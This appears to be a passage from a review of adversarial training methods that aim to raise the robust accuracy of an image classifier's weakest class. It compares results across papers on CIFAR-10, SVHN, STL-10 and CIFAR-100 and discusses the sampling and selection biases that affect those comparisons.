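| Method | From scratch | Fine-tuned from TRADES | Fine-tuned from TRADES with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
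| TRADES, or the network before fine-tuning | 49.1%, 20.7% | 52.5%, 23.2% | 56.2%, 25.8% |
| WAT | 46.2%, 30.7% | – | – |
| FAAL | 49.1%, 33.7% | 52.5%, 35.4% | 53.9%, 37.0% |
| Spectral penalty, $\gamma=0$ | 49.9%, 33.8% | 53.5%, 36.3% | 54.7%, 37.0% |
| Spectral penalty, $\gamma=0.1$ | 49.7%, 34.9% | 53.4%, 35.6% | 54.5%, 37.6% |

The penalty's worst-class accuracy exceeded FAAL's by at most 1.2 points, or twelve test images. Its advantage in average accuracy was more consistent, at 0.5 to 1.0 points in every column. The penalty also helped networks trained with a million extra generated images. For the largest network, worst-class accuracy rose from 35.1% to 39.3%, while average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7%.

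The effect of the penalty's strength is less clear. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, worst-class accuracy was 12.9%, 21.5%, 24.4%, 33.8% and 30.1%. The method builds on TRADES, so the run with $\alpha=0$ should match TRADES at 20.7%, but its figures are identical to those of PGD training. The best setting, $\alpha=0.3$, gained 21 points over the $\alpha=0$ run but 13 over TRADES, and $\alpha=0.1$ gained only 0.8 points over TRADES.

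The penalty has little effect on overfitting. Jin and colleagues found similar training curves with and without it, and the average gap between training and test accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.5 points with the penalty and 6.1 with TRADES. This 0.6-point difference cannot by itself explain a 13-point gain on the worst class. Most of that gain probably comes from redistributing errors among the classes, which is also how class weights work.

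## Measured gains and how certain they are

The same method can score very differently in different papers. Three groups used ordinary adversarial training on a small residual network for CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack. Accuracy on the weakest class was 12.6% in Pethick and colleagues' experiments, 12.9% in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* and 18.8% in Zhi and colleagues' experiments. This six-point spread is larger than the differences between the best methods, so a ranking means little unless one group trained and tested all the networks in it.

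### Comparisons within one set of experiments

Zhi and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They trained networks with seven methods for 100 epochs against 10-step PGD, using the earlier methods' public code. Each cell in the table gives average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. The SVHN and STL-10 networks are ResNet-18s.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
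|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0, 18.8 | 47.5, 22.3 | 47.3, 31.9 | 33.9, 5.8 |
| TRADES | 49.5, 24.5 | 52.2, 27.7 | 50.5, 29.5 | 34.7, 9.0 |
| FRL-RWRM | 46.1, 26.4 | 49.4, 27.4 | 47.0, 33.2 | 31.6, 10.5 |
| BAT | 44.9, 21.9 | 45.2, 25.0 | 24.6, 15.8 | 22.0, 3.9 |
| CFOL | 43.0, 22.1 | 48.2, 27.8 | 37.0, 27.6 | 23.0, 6.1 |
| WAT | 46.8, 30.9 | 50.1, 30.3 | 47.0, 33.3 | 29.7, 11.6 |
| CODAT | 46.6, 32.3 | 50.2, 33.4 | 46.3, 38.6 | 29.5, 13.3 |

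CODAT has the best worst-class accuracy in every column, and its average accuracy is always within a point of WAT's. Its worst-class lead over WAT ranges from 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network to 5.3 points on SVHN. The two methods build on different losses. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, CODAT gained 13.5 points over plain adversarial training, its starting point, while WAT gained 6.4 over TRADES, but their final results were close.

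*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* has the other useful comparison. All its networks are Preact-ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack | Average, clean | Worst class, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.4% | 12.9% | 82.7% | 55.8% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 20.7% | 82.5% | 66.1% |
| CFA with TRADES | 50.1% | 26.5% | 80.4% | 66.2% |
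| WAT | 46.2% | 30.7% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| FAAL | 49.1% | 33.7% | 82.2% | 62.9% |
| FAAL with TRADES | 48.5% | 33.6% | 81.6% | 68.9% |

FAAL beat WAT by 3.0 points in worst-class accuracy and 2.9 points in average accuracy. The two versions of FAAL reached almost the same worst-class accuracy even though their baselines were nearly 8 points apart, so the starting loss seems to matter little once the class weights take effect. Part of FAAL's higher average accuracy probably comes from the parameter averaging described earlier, which WAT doesn't use.

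None of the four methods' papers compares FAAL with CFOL or CODAT. Zhi and colleagues name CFOL and FAAL as the two methods most similar to CODAT, but only CFOL appears in their tables. FAAL beat WAT by a larger margin than CODAT did, which would put FAAL ahead of CODAT, but this ranking isn't reliable because the two sets of experiments differ in training length and use of parameter averaging.

### Rankings across attacks, and CFOL in a rerun

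The ranking of the methods also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Zhi and colleagues measured 32.3% for CFOL's weakest class under 100-step PGD, third behind CODAT and WAT and 3.8 points above TRADES. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, CFOL fell 10.2 points to 22.1%, 2.4 points below TRADES, while WAT fell 5.4 points and CODAT 5.0. CODAT and WAT came first and second under all three attacks.

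CFOL's accuracy on the weakest class under AutoAttack was similar in the rerun (22.1%) and the original paper (20.7%). Its gain over ERM shrank from 8.1 to 3.3 points because the ERM baseline was stronger in the rerun, and the loss in average accuracy grew from 2.0 to 4.0 points. On the larger network, CFOL gained 5.5 points on the worst class and 0.7 on average.

CFOL did worst in the rerun on SVHN and STL-10. On SVHN it was below ERM on both measures. On STL-10 under PGD, it gained 2.6 points on the worst class and lost 10.4 on average, whereas Pethick and colleagues had found a worst-class gain of 6.4 points and a slight rise in the average.

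On STL-10, CFOL's average accuracy on clean images was 51.6%, against 64.3% for ERM. The class weights can hardly explain this drop. Over the 500,000 draws in training (100 epochs of 5,000 images), at the step size used in the rerun, a 50-point gap in training error between two classes would make the ratio of their Hedge weights only about 1.6 by the end, and half the draws are uniform over the classes anyway. CFOL should therefore have trained much like ERM. Some other difference in the training setup probably caused most of the drop, so this result is weak evidence about CFOL's objective.

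WAT's results have been easier to reproduce. Its worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 30.1% in the original paper by Li and Liu, and 30.7% and 30.9% in the two later sets of experiments. On the larger network, it was 30.7% in the original paper and 30.3% in the rerun.

### Error from the test images and from the training run

A class accuracy is a proportion, so its standard error on $n$ test images is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is the true accuracy. At 30% accuracy on the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of one class, the standard error is 1.4 points. For the difference between two such accuracies, it would be 2.0 points if the networks were tested on separate images. Testing both on the same images reduces this error because they misclassify many of the same images. If exactly one network is correct on 20% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points.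 On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, CODAT's 1.4-point lead over WAT is 14 images, and FAAL's lead is 30 images.

Variation between training runs is a larger source of error than the choice of test images. In the three-seed runs of Pethick and colleagues, worst-class accuracy under PGD averaged 30.8% for CFOL and 20.7% for ERM, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 2.5 points. The difference of 10 points has a standard error of 3.3, and with so few runs its 95% confidence interval extends from about −0.5 to 21 points, which on its own just includes zero. Worst-class accuracy also rose on every other dataset and network that Pethick and colleagues tried, which strengthens the case for CFOL.

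Neither *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* nor the paper by Zhi and colleagues reports the spread between runs. If single runs of FAAL and WAT vary as much as ERM did, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, which is more than FAAL's lead. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 11 runs of each method. WAT's results agree closely across three groups, which suggests that it varies less than this, but there is no comparable evidence for FAAL or CODAT.

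CODAT's advantage over WAT is more credible because it holds across datasets. CODAT did better on the worst class under AutoAttack in all four columns of the first table, and by one image on CIFAR-100. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five comparisons by chance about one time in 16. The SVHN result is the most convincing because the test set averages about 2,600 images per class, which makes the sampling error much smaller than CODAT's 5.3-point lead.

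The worst-class results on CIFAR-100 are too imprecise to rank the methods. In experiments by Zhi and colleagues, CFOL and CODAT scored 2% on the weakest class under AutoAttack, and the other five methods scored 1%. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, WAT and FAAL scored 3%, CFA 2% and TRADES 1%. Each class has 100 test images, so one percentage point is one image, and a score of 2% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 0.2% and 7%. WAT scored 1% in the first set of experiments and 3% in the second.

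Even the CIFAR-100 averages should be read with caution. The TRADES figures in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* match Li and Liu's to the last digit on both clean and attacked images, so they probably come from the same run. In the table by Zhi and colleagues, all four of WAT's averages are whole percentages, while those of every other method have two decimals. Rounding or a smaller test sample would explain this.

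### The lowest class and the best network

The reported worst-class accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. The class that comes last is often one that happened to do badly on these particular images. If four classes each have a true accuracy of 30% and a standard error of 1.4 points, the lowest of the four estimates will average about 28.5%.

With 100 classes and few test images per class, the downward bias in measured worst-class accuracy can be larger than the measured accuracy. Suppose the twenty hardest classes of CIFAR-100 each have a true accuracy of 4%. With 100 test images per class, the lowest of the twenty scores will average 0.9%, and at least one class will score zero in more than a quarter of such tests.

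Random error tends to make the lowest measured class accuracy fall below the true minimum, and this bias can hide part of the gain from worst-class training. ERM can leave one class well below the rest, in which case the bias is close to zero. The bias is larger when a method raises the weakest classes to similar accuracies, because whichever class scores lowest probably does so partly by chance. The true gain on the worst class can then be a point or two larger than the measured gain. Researchers could avoid this bias by using half of the test images to find the weakest class and the other half to measure its accuracy.

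Choosing the best network by its accuracy on the test images makes it look better than it is. Among ten equally good networks whose measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest-scoring one will look 3.8 points too good on average. Successive epochs of one run are more alike than ten separate networks, so choosing among them causes less bias, but still some. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* reports the best results under AutoAttack for its networks trained from scratch. Pethick and colleagues chose the epoch on held-out images in their main experiments, but used the test set for their larger network to match the published models they compared it with.

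Tuning causes the same bias. Zhi and colleagues chose CODAT's $\eta$ from the 20 values described earlier, but ran the older methods at settings already in use. If five of the 20 values were equally good and runs varied by 2.5 points, the best-scoring run's accuracy would be 2.9 points too high on average. That is twice CODAT's lead over WAT on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, though the bias affects that lead only if the main table reports the same run. Settings carried over from CIFAR-10 to SVHN would not have this advantage, which is another reason to give the SVHN result more weight.

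Even an unbiased rule for choosing the epoch can change a comparison. Choosing by worst-class instead of average accuracy raised accuracy on ERM's weakest class by 5.1 points and on CFOL's by 0.6. A worst-class method therefore looks better against a baseline chosen by average accuracy than against one chosen by worst-class accuracy.

### Two composite scores that are the same score

Like Li and Liu with their score $\rho$, Zhi and colleagues combine the two accuracies in one number, the fairness elasticity coefficient (FEC). Let $B$ and $B_w$ be the baseline's average and worst-class accuracy, and $A$ and $A_w$ those of the new method. The two scores are

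$$\rho = \frac{A_w - B_w}{B_w} - \frac{B - A}{B}, \qquad \mathrm{FEC} = \frac{\exp\big((A_w-B_w)/B_w\big)}{\exp\big((B-A)/B\big)} = e^{\rho}$$

Zhi and colleagues' coefficient is only the exponential of $\rho$, so the two always rank methods in the same order against a given baseline. The paper presents the coefficient as a new measure modelled on elasticity in economics, but an economic elasticity would divide one relative change by the other.

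For CODAT on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy rose by 13.5 points from 18.8%, a relative gain of 71.8%, and average accuracy fell by a relative 0.9%. This gives $\rho = 0.709$ and a coefficient of 2.03, as published. The coefficient depends on the baseline just as $\rho$ does. WAT's coefficient would be 1.40 against TRADES in its original paper and is 1.89 against ERM in the rerun, although WAT's own accuracies differ by less than a point between the two.

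Both scores also set how many points of average accuracy one point of worst-class accuracy offsets. With the CIFAR-10 baseline of 18.8% worst-class and 47.0% average accuracy, the number is 2.5. With the CIFAR-100 baseline of 1% and 22.2%, it is 22.2, so correctly classifying one more test image in the worst class would offset losing all average accuracy, a trade few users would accept.

One image can change either score by 1 or more on CIFAR-100. CODAT's coefficient under AutoAttack is 2.81, but it would be 1.03 with one fewer correct image in its weakest class. Under 100-step PGD, where the baseline classifies two images correctly in its weakest class instead of one, BAT has the highest coefficient, 3.25, and one fewer correct image would reduce it to 1.97. Li and Liu report a $\rho$ of 0.90 for FRL-RW on CIFAR-100, which would be −0.10 with one fewer correct image. Neither score can be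 computed when the baseline has zero accuracy on its weakest class, as it did on CIFAR-100 in the experiments of Pethick and colleagues. Reporting the two accuracies separately avoids these problems.

### Does the gain require a worst-case objective?

Several methods improve the weakest class without solving for the worst class weights. In the second table above, CFA, an earlier method, raised worst-class accuracy by 5.8 points over TRADES and average accuracy by one point. FAAL raised worst-class accuracy another 7 points but lowered the average by one. The spectral penalty from the previous section matched FAAL without a class player.

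Zhao and colleagues describe DAFA (2024) as giving each class its own loss weight and perturbation margin, tuned to encourage trade-offs in robustness between similar classes. This fits the errors on CIFAR-10, where models mostly confuse cats with dogs and other animals. A single weight per class, as in CFOL or CODAT, raises the priority of cats against every other class, including trucks, which models rarely confuse with cats.

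Zhao and colleagues change the labels instead of the weights. Label smoothing with coefficient $s$ sets the target probability of the true class to $1-s$ and divides $s$ equally among the others. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 once with $s=0.2$ for every class and once with $s=0.05$ for hard classes and $s=0.35$ for easy ones.

| Labels | Hardest class | Second-hardest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
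| Same smoothing for all classes | 24.2% | 30.9% | 52.1% |
| Less smoothing for hard classes | 30.2% | 39.1% | 52.4% |

The effect resembles a class weight that depends on the network's confidence. With cross-entropy, the push on the true class's score is the target probability, $1 - s$, minus the network's current probability. If the network gives the true class of a hard image a probability of 0.3, lowering $s$ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the push from 0.5 to 0.65. For an easy image already at 0.6, raising $s$ from 0.2 to 0.35 cuts the push from 0.2 to 0.05. Above a probability of 0.65, the push reverses, so training stops making the network more confident on easy classes.

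Accuracy on the hardest class rose by 6 points with no loss in average accuracy, which is a better tradeoff than CFOL achieved in its own paper, and it required no game between players. However, someone had to identify the hard classes beforehand, as with hand-set class weights. The accuracies were also measured with PGD, and the CFOL rerun shows how much rankings under PGD and AutoAttack can differ.

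Anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), the full method of Zhao and colleagues, makes the adjustment automatic. A smaller student network learns from the predicted probabilities of a robust teacher. The method divides the teacher's scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. It uses a lower temperature for classes on which the student has a high error, which makes their labels sharper. For example, if the teacher's scores for two classes differ by 2, the favoured class gets a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2.

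ABSLD's stated constraint is that every class should have the same risk, so its objective is equality rather than worst-class performance. Its theorem states that using sharper labels for a hard class and smoother labels for an easy one shrinks the gap between their risks, but the gap would also shrink if the hard class stayed the same and the easy class got worse. Zhao and colleagues judge overall performance by a normalized standard deviation across classes. As with the variance, a model can score well on this measure when its classes are all similarly weak. They also report that adding class weights and margins improves ABSLD further, which suggests that labels and weights have partly different effects.

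A worst-case objective can therefore produce these gains, but it isn't required. Its practical advantage is that it finds the hard classes and sets their weights with one or two settings to tune. A shared test with AutoAttack and several seeds would be needed to show whether it also gives higher worst-class accuracy than DAFA or ABSLD. Every method would need to use the same teacher or none, because a teacher is an extra source of robustness that CFOL, WAT, FAAL and CODAT don't have.

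### Auditing models after training

Everything so far compares training methods. *GF-Score* instead audits finished models, and does so without attacking them. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, let $\sigma_j$ be the model's output for class $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The image's score is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{\sigma_y - \max_{j\ne y}\sigma_j,\; 0\Big\}$$

The per-image score $g$ is zero when the model misclassifies the clean image and at most 1.25 otherwise. It gives a lower bound on the perturbation's Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length, not on its largest pixel change. The score for a class is the average of $g$ over its images.

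The paper then summarizes the class scores in four ways: the lowest score, the range between highest and lowest, a Gini coefficient (the measure economists use for income inequality), and the mean score minus half the range. It applies these measures to 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Their training methods vary, but none targets the worst class. The table shows four of the 17 CIFAR-10 models.

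| Model | RobustBench robust accuracy | Mean score | Lowest class | Range | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin, wide network, extra data | 78.8% | 0.526 | 0.335 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Gowal 2020 | 74.5% | 0.111 | 0.046 | 0.121 | 0.192 |
| Augustin 2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Engstrom 2019 | 69.2% | 0.126 | 0.024 | 0.234 | 0.327 |

*GF-Score* concludes that more robust models tend to have greater disparity between classes, but this depends on how disparity is measured. Across the 17 models, the range of class scores has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the mean score. However, the range grows when all scores grow in proportion. The Gini coefficient doesn't, and its rank correlation with the mean score is −0.81, so models with higher scores tend to be more equal relative to their mean. Their weakest classes also tend to score higher (rank correlation 0.93), so average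 and worst-class robustness don't conflict among these models.

The scores also depend on how confident each model is. Gowal 2020 has a slightly higher robust accuracy than Augustin 2020 but less than a quarter of its mean score. To correct for this, the paper rescales the outputs by a temperature chosen to make the scores agree as closely as possible with the models' clean accuracies. This raises the rank correlation between the scores and robust accuracy from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10.

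Sampling error also limits the audit. With 1,000 images per class, the paper's bound puts all ten class scores within 0.069 of their true values with 95% probability. Seven of the 17 models have a lowest class score below 0.069, so the true values of those scores could be zero under this bound. The bound is conservative, and the actual errors are probably smaller. ImageNet's test set has only 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, and the same formula gives a margin of 0.41. The two ImageNet models with a lowest score of 0.000 have hardly learned their worst class, even without an attacker, because a model gets that score only if it misclassifies, or very nearly misclassifies, almost every clean image of the class.
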